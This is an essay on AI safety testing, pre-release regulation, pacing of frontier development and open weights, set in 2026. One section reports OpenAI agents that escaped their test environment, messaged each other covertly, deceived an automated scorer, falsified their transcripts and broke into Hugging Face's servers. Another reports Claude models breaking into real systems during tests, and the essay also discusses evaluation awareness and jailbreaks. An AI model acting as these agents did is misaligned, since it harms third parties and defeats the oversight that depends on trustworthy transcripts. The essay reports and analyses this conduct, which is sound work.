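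Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak. The company still expected someone to find one eventually. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find and narrow ones not very useful, and it kept customer data for 30 days so staff could detect and study attacks.

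Other tests measure how much a model can help someone with bad intentions. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a statement by Amodei that worrying results from biological uplift trials were one reason Anthropic put strong biological safeguards on its models. This kind of finding supports the second premise, because the tests changed what the company released.

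Testers miss things partly because there are so few of them. If a model has 200 million users and one in 10,000 spends an hour trying to get round its safeguards, those users together spend 20,000 hours on it. More testing time helps, although no private test will match the variety of what the public tries.

Time to test helps less if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well only until the test ends, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic concedes that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March and disagreed with it mainly about evaluation awareness. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when developers publish scores on alignment tests, outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the model safer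 or taught it to score well.

Tests can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, as is usual in such tests.

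Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts, and the company found the fourth case, from January, only in August, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is reassuring about the number of incidents, but a developer that takes seven months to notice a break-in during its own tests cannot yet promise regulators that it knows what its models do.

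### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents caused a much larger accident when they escaped their testing environment and attacked companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

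From 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work in isolation. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

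Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the secret strings without solving the tasks. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a string obtained by cheating, so they organised large projects to deceive it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the group. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents broke into the company's servers, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the others.

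Agents also learned to falsify their records, so that a transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. All the examples were small trials. The falsification was aimed at the scorer, not people, but human investigators rely on the same transcripts.

OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and on 26 June agents gained administrator access to the package store. Wijk and colleagues did not judge whether OpenAI should have acted on these earlier signs, because the agreed scope excluded the earlier training incidents and how well the company's safeguards worked.

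The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, took no payment and agreed that the company could redact non-public information. They could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent, to get through roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Even so, their work considerably changed public understanding of the attack on Hugging Face, which people had previously thought involved one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

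Cotra writes that the attack and similar incidents, together with faster progress, led a number of researchers and industry leaders to favour slowing development soon. Cotra also writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. The cautious also see the attack as a reason to test models before a company's own staff use them widely, since OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved.

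Accelerationists can point to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. On that reading, OpenAI needed better isolation and monitoring in its laboratory rather than a longer wait before release. Supporters of open weights point out that Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself.

Accelerationists are right about the remedy, but their explanation of the cause is too reassuring. Poor isolation explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack they knew was wrong. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also wrote to Congress blaming its own incidents on the configuration error rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation.

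### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that any severe misalignment its tests had missed was very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour. It supported the second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, how it had trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests.

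*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view in October. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

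A finding that a model is safe because it lacks some ability no longer applies once the developer trains a more capable one. This is a problem for anyone who wants release to depend on tests. The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

METR had much more access for its next review, including to extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. So two competent assessors can agree about the danger and still disagree about whether a model has crossed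 a threshold. If a law tied release to such a threshold, that disagreement would become a legal dispute.

Earlier outside assessments also depended on developers' goodwill. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI volunteered for the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents inside their own companies.

### Claude Mythos and limited release

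In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected government and technology partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the companies with access maintained critical infrastructure, and Anthropic wanted them to find and patch weaknesses in it. Amodei believed that models like Mythos could disrupt the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security.

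A head start is valuable here because a patch permanently removes a weakness for anyone who installs it. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a less powerful model than its new Mythos 5, to customers worldwide with safeguards against cybersecurity misuse. The same plan would work less well for biology, because giving a model to hospitals first would not make their patients immune to a new disease.

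Limited release also leaves a private company to decide whose systems to protect first. A small software project outside the programme faced the same attackers without the programme's help. Some critics think self-interest influences Anthropic's safety decisions in general. Amodei counts delaying Mythos among the choices that cost the company money. Mowshowitz accepts that those choices were expensive, but he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

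Amodei himself worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments. That is a good reason to treat programmes like Glasswing as a stopgap, and to give the public some say over who gets access if the programmes last more than a few months.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

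The government issued the order under its export powers and cited national security, but its letter did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown officials a narrow jailbreak, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. *Fable's Return and Fallout* traces the order to researchers at Amazon who had used the model to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only minor vulnerabilities and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

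On 26 June the government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Some customers then complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and handled fewer coding tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that it was passing some routine coding work to an older, weaker model, and promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests.

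If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is accurate, officials applied something close to a standard of perfect safety. Anthropic argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases, since narrow jailbreaks can get past every developer's safeguards. It also said that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The company had an interest in saying so, and the government never published its evidence. But whatever the evidence, an unexplained order three days after release is a poor template for a testing regime.

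Supporters of open weights cite the episode as a warning because customers lost a working product overnight through no fault of their own. That could not have happened with downloaded weights. Supporters of caution want to keep the ability to cut off access to a model in case one really is dangerous.

The government also required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. That same month, GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, with some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off for the test. The preview covered the models' capabilities, but even an examiner who knows exactly what a model can do may not know how it will behave when it has an impossible task and a thousand other agents to work with.

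### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Amodei wants a statutory version of this power, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. A government agency, or a private body that the government authorises and inspects, would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The testers would look at four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. Developers would also have to protect their weights from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

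Until 2026 Anthropic campaigned mainly for transparency laws, because nobody knew how the risks would appear or how to test for them. Amodei grants that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that rules written early can miss the main danger. He has seen this in Anthropic's own voluntary policies, where requirements that mattered little could take up 95 per cent of the effort. He now wants more than transparency laws because he thinks Mythos and similar models have made the risks concrete.

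#### Immature tests

Cotra's essay challenges that judgement. She writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI might undermine human control, and that it is premature to talk of auditing companies' safety claims when companies don't make claims precise enough to check. She wants developers to publish their evidence so that researchers can develop standards. Requiring developers to prove that a model is safe amounts to a ban if nobody knows how to prove it.

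The reply is stronger for some risks than for others. Testers can already measure whether a model finds software vulnerabilities or helps novices with dangerous biology, so a regulator could set limits for those abilities now. For loss of control, a law could require developers to disclose their evidence and let outsiders examine it, but not set a pass mark until the science improves. Amodei would get only part of what he wants, but METR's reviews suggest that a pass mark for misalignment would be largely guesswork for now.

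#### Advantages for incumbents

*Fable's Return and Fallout* questions government gates because they could let only a few companies' models through and lead to regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Thousands of hours of expert testing might cost a few million dollars, which is little for a company training frontier models but a lot for a university. Amodei's threshold for computing power would exempt most small developers, though not a new company trying to reach the frontier. A public testing agency that based its fees on revenue would help such a company more.

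Large developers can also influence the rules directly. In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that it would override significant parts of state law and seemed to make it extremely hard for the government to block any company's model. Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger in some ways than a rival proposal, but not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. The episode is a good reason for legislators to write the thresholds and blocking powers themselves, though it doesn't show that testing laws inherently favour incumbents.

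#### Drift into delay

Critics also expect a short test to grow into a long approval process. The public blames regulators for disasters they allow but seldom for benefits they delay, so a cautious official will keep asking for one more study. Amodei deplores the seven to eight years that drug approval takes, but his own proposal could lead to similar delays.

Giving the testers a deadline to object, say 60 days, would help the developer plan. But if the model could be released automatically when the deadline passed, the burden of proof would shift back to the government. A compromise is to start the 60 days only once the developer has handed over the model and the evidence the testers need, which gives both sides a reason to be quick.

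Political abuse is harder to prevent. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company declined to supply its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Officials with a general power to block releases could punish a company for a refusal like that. Amodei would limit the power to his four risks and add protections against favouritism. Courts would probably have to enforce those protections, and in a market where a lead lasts months, a company might win its case too late to benefit.

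### Testing duties in law by late 2026

California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on frontier AI by October 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In these states, Amodei supported requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. He now wants officials to have the power to block a release, which that approach does not give them.

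Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by red-teaming, and to reduce the serious risks they find. It does not make them seek approval before release.

The US government had mostly chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). An executive order accompanied it, and the vice-president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

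In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary with the developer's size. Two Republican representatives, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced it in July with support from at least one Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Three weeks later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework of principles for legislation that would give the federal government a role in testing AI (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

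## Whether restraint works when rivals continue

American rules bind companies that operate in America, but a developer in Beijing can publish a model whatever Congress decides. Many people oppose restraint for this reason, arguing that if we slow down and our rivals don't, someone worse or less careful will develop the technology anyway. "We" can mean a country, usually the United States facing China, or a single company facing its competitors.

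The argument against slowing down while rivals continue depends on four claims. Rivals must be close enough to overtake us while we wait. They must be unwilling to slow down in return. Their lead must be worse than ours, because they would either take more risks in building AI or put it to worse use. And our slowing down must not slow them. Any of these claims can be false even if the others are true. A developer two years ahead can spend six months on safety and still be ahead, and a follower that learns mainly by copying the leader has less to copy when the leader slows.

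Even if all four claims are true, they are arguments only against slowing down alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a dialogue in which a supporter of a pause keeps proposing that America and China pause together, and an opponent keeps answering that China will race ahead while America pauses. The supporter would rather discuss harder problems, such as whether China would refuse, or agree and then secretly cheat. The supporter adds that a mutual pause would stop the training of new models but let people in both countries keep using existing ones.

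### One argument, three conclusions

Accelerationists conclude that governments should restrict their own developers as little as possible, while some cautious developers conclude they should build frontier models themselves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) applies the same reasoning to companies. Monitoring and delays cost money, so a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leading companies paused now, Decker expects the others to catch up and everyone to adopt riskier strategies. The start-up Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the company.

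Some supporters of open weights conclude that American companies should publish more models. They argue that people who want a model they can download will otherwise choose a Chinese one, and their software will come to depend on it. The Microsoft letter refers to American leadership in its title.

These conclusions conflict because each group defines winning differently. An American company that publishes a strong model's weights may gain users abroad, which helps if the goal is adoption. But Chinese developers get the weights too, which hurts if the goal is to keep a lead in capability that careful developers can use to work on safety.

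### When slowing down pays

Suppose we and one rival can each race or slow down. We value a good outcome at 100 if we lead, and a catastrophe at 0. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both slow down, 30 per cent if only one races and 40 per cent if both race. A developer that races alone arrives first, and otherwise each side has an even chance of doing so. The table shows our average payoff for three values of a good outcome in which the rival leads. All the numbers are illustrative.

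| | Rival's lead worth 50 | Rival's lead worth 70 | Rival's lead worth 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 67.5 | 76.5 | 85.5 |
| We race, rival slows | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| We slow, rival races | 35 | 49 | 63 |
| Both race | 45 | 51 | 57 |

If both sides race, for example, and our lead is worth 100 to us and the rival's is worth 50, we have a 60 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and an even chance of leading. Our expected payoff is then 0.6 × (100 + 50)/2, or 45.

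At that value, racing is better for us whatever the rival does. We get 70 instead of 67.5 if it slows down, and 45 instead of 35 if it races. If the rival reasons the same way, both race and get 45, when both could have had 67.5 by slowing down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the solution is an agreement with penalties for breaking it.

When the rival's lead is worth 70 to us, we do best to slow down if the rival does and race if it races. Neither side gains by breaking an agreement to slow down that the other keeps, so they mainly need a reliable way to check compliance. When the rival's lead is worth 90, we should slow down even if the rival races. With these risks, slowing together beats racing alone once the rival's lead is worth more than about 56, and slowing alone beats a two-way race above 75.

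Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still disagree about whether to slow down alone, if one of them thinks much worse of the rival. Buterin, who has sympathy for open-weights laboratories in China, would presumably view a Chinese lead more favorably than most American officials do.

So far we have assumed that the rival's choice doesn't depend on ours. If a rival that is racing might slow down because we did, slowing down first can be the better choice even when we dislike the rival. The chance that the rival follows us has to be above 31 per cent when its lead is worth 50, and above 7 per cent when its lead is worth 70.

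Both sides also start level in the table. A developer with a long lead can slow down to reduce the risk and still arrive first. But slowing down early uses up some of that lead, which the developer might need more later, when its models are more dangerous.

### Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with its weights to follow on 27 July. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It also outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking of text models, at roughly 40 per cent lower cost.

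No Chinese model had led that coding ranking before, and David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House on technology, called the result "concerning". He wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. He argued that other countries would ignore American rules, so the rules would only hold America back. Sacks would still address risks "in a targeted way", but he wants developers to be free to innovate without permission, as he says they were when America won the internet.

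Axios interprets Sacks's post as a response to Anthropic's proposal, made five weeks earlier, to let the government block unsafe models. On that reading, Sacks is objecting that the US would create an approval process that China will never follow.

Kimi K3 is good evidence that rivals are close, at least in some kinds of work. But it does little to show that approval gates would let them catch up, because Moonshot got this close when American developers faced no statutory approval process, and the government's suspension of Fable 5 had lasted less than three weeks. A company can also train its next model while it waits for approval to release the current one, although it may lose customers to a cheaper rival and have less money for training later.

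Sacks has a stronger point about safety. American regulators cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights. Once people can download a model with some dangerous ability, holding back an American model with the same ability prevents little harm. Gates are more useful for models well ahead of anything rivals have published. The developers of those models also lose the least by waiting a few weeks.

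### American chips and Chinese progress

One reply to Sacks is that Chinese developers are less independent than the race argument assumes. They train partly on the outputs of American models and run much of their work on American chips.

If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, an American slowdown would slow them too, because they would have fewer new American outputs to learn from. Amodei called in July for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", but Buterin has a hard time taking the label "distillation attackers" seriously, and the Microsoft letter defended distillation as a widely used technique. It is hard to tell from outside how heavily Chinese developers rely on it, though Moonshot can clearly do original work as well. Willison notes that Kimi K3 designed a chip to run a very small model built on its own architecture.

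The dependence on chips is easier for Washington to use, because the government already controls exports of advanced chips. Tighter controls could let American developers slow down without losing their lead. Suppose a Chinese developer improves as fast as the Americans do but starts six months behind. If losing chips halved its speed, the Americans could halve theirs and stay just as far ahead. But controls may achieve much less, because Chinese companies may find ways round them, and they give Chinese manufacturers more reason to make their own chips.

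Amodei wants both a slower pace and tighter chip controls. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei supports three chip bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) and thinks America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The controls make a slower pace harder to negotiate, since Beijing has less reason to cooperate with a government that is cutting off its chips. Some cooperation is still possible, though. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

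### The turn towards pacing

On 28 July, the day after Moonshot's planned date for publishing Kimi K3's weights, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools needed to pace frontier AI deliberately.

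By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatories. Support extended beyond Anthropic to the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Several signatories added comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI used the race argument as a reason for coordination, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved.

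The signatories wanted slowing down to be possible, but did not ask anyone to do it yet. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic, calls the ability to slow down "capability restraint" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, and treats it as one of three things that safe development depends on, along with progress in safety research and the ability to measure risk.

Amodei went further in September, writing that he had become convinced that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Willison gives early examples of AI speeding up its developers' work: Claude wrote 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI used Sol to cut the cost of running its models by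 20 per cent.

Amodei's other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he feared that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned swarm of agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He did not regret that the 2023 pause never happened. Models at that time could not deceive people well or act coherently on their own, so using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". Researchers now have suitable models to study, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. As in Bostrom's calculations, the delay is worth most when researchers can use it to reduce the danger quickly.

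Sam Altman agreed the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to admit independent evaluators. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), which objects to letting the industry police itself, reports that Elon Musk also responded favourably. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) calls this a rare moment of agreement between the major laboratories but notes that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

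The White House accord that six companies signed at the end of September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, outlines a possible law.

| Proposal | What it asks for | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | US support for developing tools to pace AI | Nobody |
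| Amodei's first step, September | Outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises |
| Amodei's second step | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Nobody yet; eventually frontier companies in democratic countries |
| Amodei's third step | Coordination with authoritarian governments, with checks on compliance | Nobody yet; eventually the governments that agree |
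| White House accord, September | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Six companies, voluntarily |
| Amodei's outline for a law, November | Risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing | Nobody unless Congress acts; Anthropic has voluntarily taken first steps |

None of these proposals yet forces a company to train its models more slowly. The firmest promise is inspection by embedded evaluators, who would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Inspection alone doesn't slow training, but where each side would slow down if it could trust the other to do the same, reliable inspectors would remove much of the reason to race. Anthropic had begun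 working with such evaluators by November.

Amodei still uses part of the race argument. He calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. His position is consistent as long as the slowdown delays America by less than its lead, so his plan depends on the size of that lead and therefore on chip controls.

He also argues that Anthropic in particular should stay in front, because a leading company that adopts safe practices puts pressure on others to copy them. He calls this a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

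Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad bargain, because Anthropic sets off a race to superintelligence along with the race to the top, and its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. This weakens the case for staying at the frontier, since Anthropic could slow down somewhat and keep some of its influence.

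### The dispute over stopping alone

In the autumn, people who agreed that AI could kill everyone argued about whether a careful company should stop. Scott Alexander called one answer SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", and wrote an essay against it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect others to keep racing. Their employees should quit, including those who work on alignment. A country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China continues.

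Alexander prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of survival lies in the fallback, Plan C, in which careful companies build up a lead and use it for safety work at the end. He objects that SURA would wreck this fallback, because if the most careful companies stop and their safety researchers resign, the less careful companies would build superintelligence without them.

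Buterin replied that a plan for a few well-meaning firms to take the lead is effectively the same as a cruder plan for national dominance. In a passage quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander answered that he had repeatedly ranked a mutual pause first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. He accepted that those companies might not agree to pause.

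Mowshowitz grants that a fallback is necessary and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but he disagrees about the effect of particular actions. He thinks extreme versions of SURA could damage Plan C but expects reasonable ones to help it, because someone who resigns and explains why may make governments and rival companies more careful. He also thinks that racing uses up time, and that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to carry on.

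The two men may disagree less than their titles suggest, since both support a global pause. The remaining question is what happens when another careful person leaves. If the company easily finds an equally good replacement, a public resignation does it little harm and may warn others. If that person was one of the few who could have found a flaw in the final system, Alexander's worry is more serious.

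Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacked the weakest form of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a frontier company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It moves the staff to alignment and product work. If others do not follow, the company resumes training.

The company can also define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, and later work with other companies and governments to strengthen the definition. That is much easier than getting several competitors to agree on a definition before anyone pauses.

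This version avoids much of the loss that Alexander fears. In the payoff table, when the rival's lead is worth 50, permanently slowing down alone leaves us 10 points worse off than a two-way race. If resuming promptly cut that loss to 2 points, the pause would be worth trying if there were at least about an 8 per cent chance that the rival would follow, instead of 31 per cent.

A rival might still pause too. It is more likely to do so if it fears a catastrophe and believes the first company would hold back for as long as it did. If it expects the first company to resume in three months, it can keep training and use the time to catch up.

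Irving also disputes the idea that companies would be more willing to promise a pause on the condition that others pause too. Such a promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors' intentions, which companies seldom do. His own plan has a similar weakness, because the company must decide whether its competitors have really paused before it resumes. Evaluators inside several companies could make that judgement much easier.

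Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to tie the pause to a test result. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. A failed test is easier to observe than a competitor's intentions, but companies still have to agree on the tests, and agreements between competitors raise antitrust issues.

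### The antitrust obstacle

A court could treat an agreement between AI companies to train more slowly much like an agreement between carmakers to release new models less often. The carmakers' agreement would give customers fewer choices and might raise prices, and antitrust law exists partly to stop such agreements. Good motives are not a reliable defence. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

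Competitors can reach the same opinion without breaking the law, so a court would look for an agreement between them. But even a small risk of a lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing pace with competitors.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and suggest a way to structure safety talks until Washington takes the lead. Instead of granting an exemption, regulators could also issue guidance stating, for example, that companies may share findings about dangerous behaviour or testing methods but may not discuss prices or release dates. Such guidance would help less with an agreement to cap the size of training runs, because a cap restricts what the companies produce.

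Anthropic can admit evaluators without any agreement, and a company that follows Irving's plan also acts alone. The plan still carries some legal risk, because a public announcement that a company will resume training unless its competitors stop could look like an invitation to collude.

Legislation avoids most of this difficulty. If Congress set a speed limit on AI that improves itself, as Amodei proposes, every American developer would have to obey it, and none would need to negotiate with a competitor. The limit wouldn't apply to Moonshot, so American officials would still need chip controls or an agreement with Beijing to affect how fast the company trains its models.

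## Openness as a route to safety

Kimi K3 rattled investors and led some policymakers in Washington to consider a crackdown on Chinese AI, as Shepard reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026). Supporters of open weights instead want American companies to publish more models, both to compete with Moonshot, Kimi's developer, and because they think publishing a model's weights makes AI safer.

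Advocates of open weights argue that people who hold the weights can examine a model in ways that a paid service doesn't allow, and that the more people examine it, the more faults they will find and help to fix. They also argue that attackers will have capable AI anyway, so defenders need equally good models that they can run themselves. If they are right, a published model is safer than an equally capable closed one, unless publication helps attackers more than it helps everyone else.

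### The July letter

The Microsoft letter of 24 July 2026 is the main public statement of this argument. Its signatories argue that closed models are not safe by default, because people can breach or misuse them and the models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If thousands of organisations rely on the same few closed models, one failure can affect all of them. With open weights, many researchers can look for weaknesses and develop safeguards. The signatories conclude that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security".

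They also accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. That is a reason to accept the risk, but it doesn't reduce it, since even a hospital with a better security team can't recall a modified model from the person misusing it.

The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, whereas supporters of testing before release put it on the developer. If a harm is irreversible, waiting for it to be demonstrated could mean waiting until it has happened. The signatories don't say whether a worrying test result would count as a demonstration.

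The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* counted 25 signatories at the letter's launch, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. It noted that the three companies that would gain most from a crackdown on open models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were missing. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

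The long list of signatories is weaker evidence about safety than it looks, because many of them, such as DoorDash, Spotify and Pinterest, are better placed to judge what models cost than how dangerous they are. Signing the letter also doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything. The signatories ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". OpenAI and Google could support all of that while keeping their best models closed.

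### What the weights reveal

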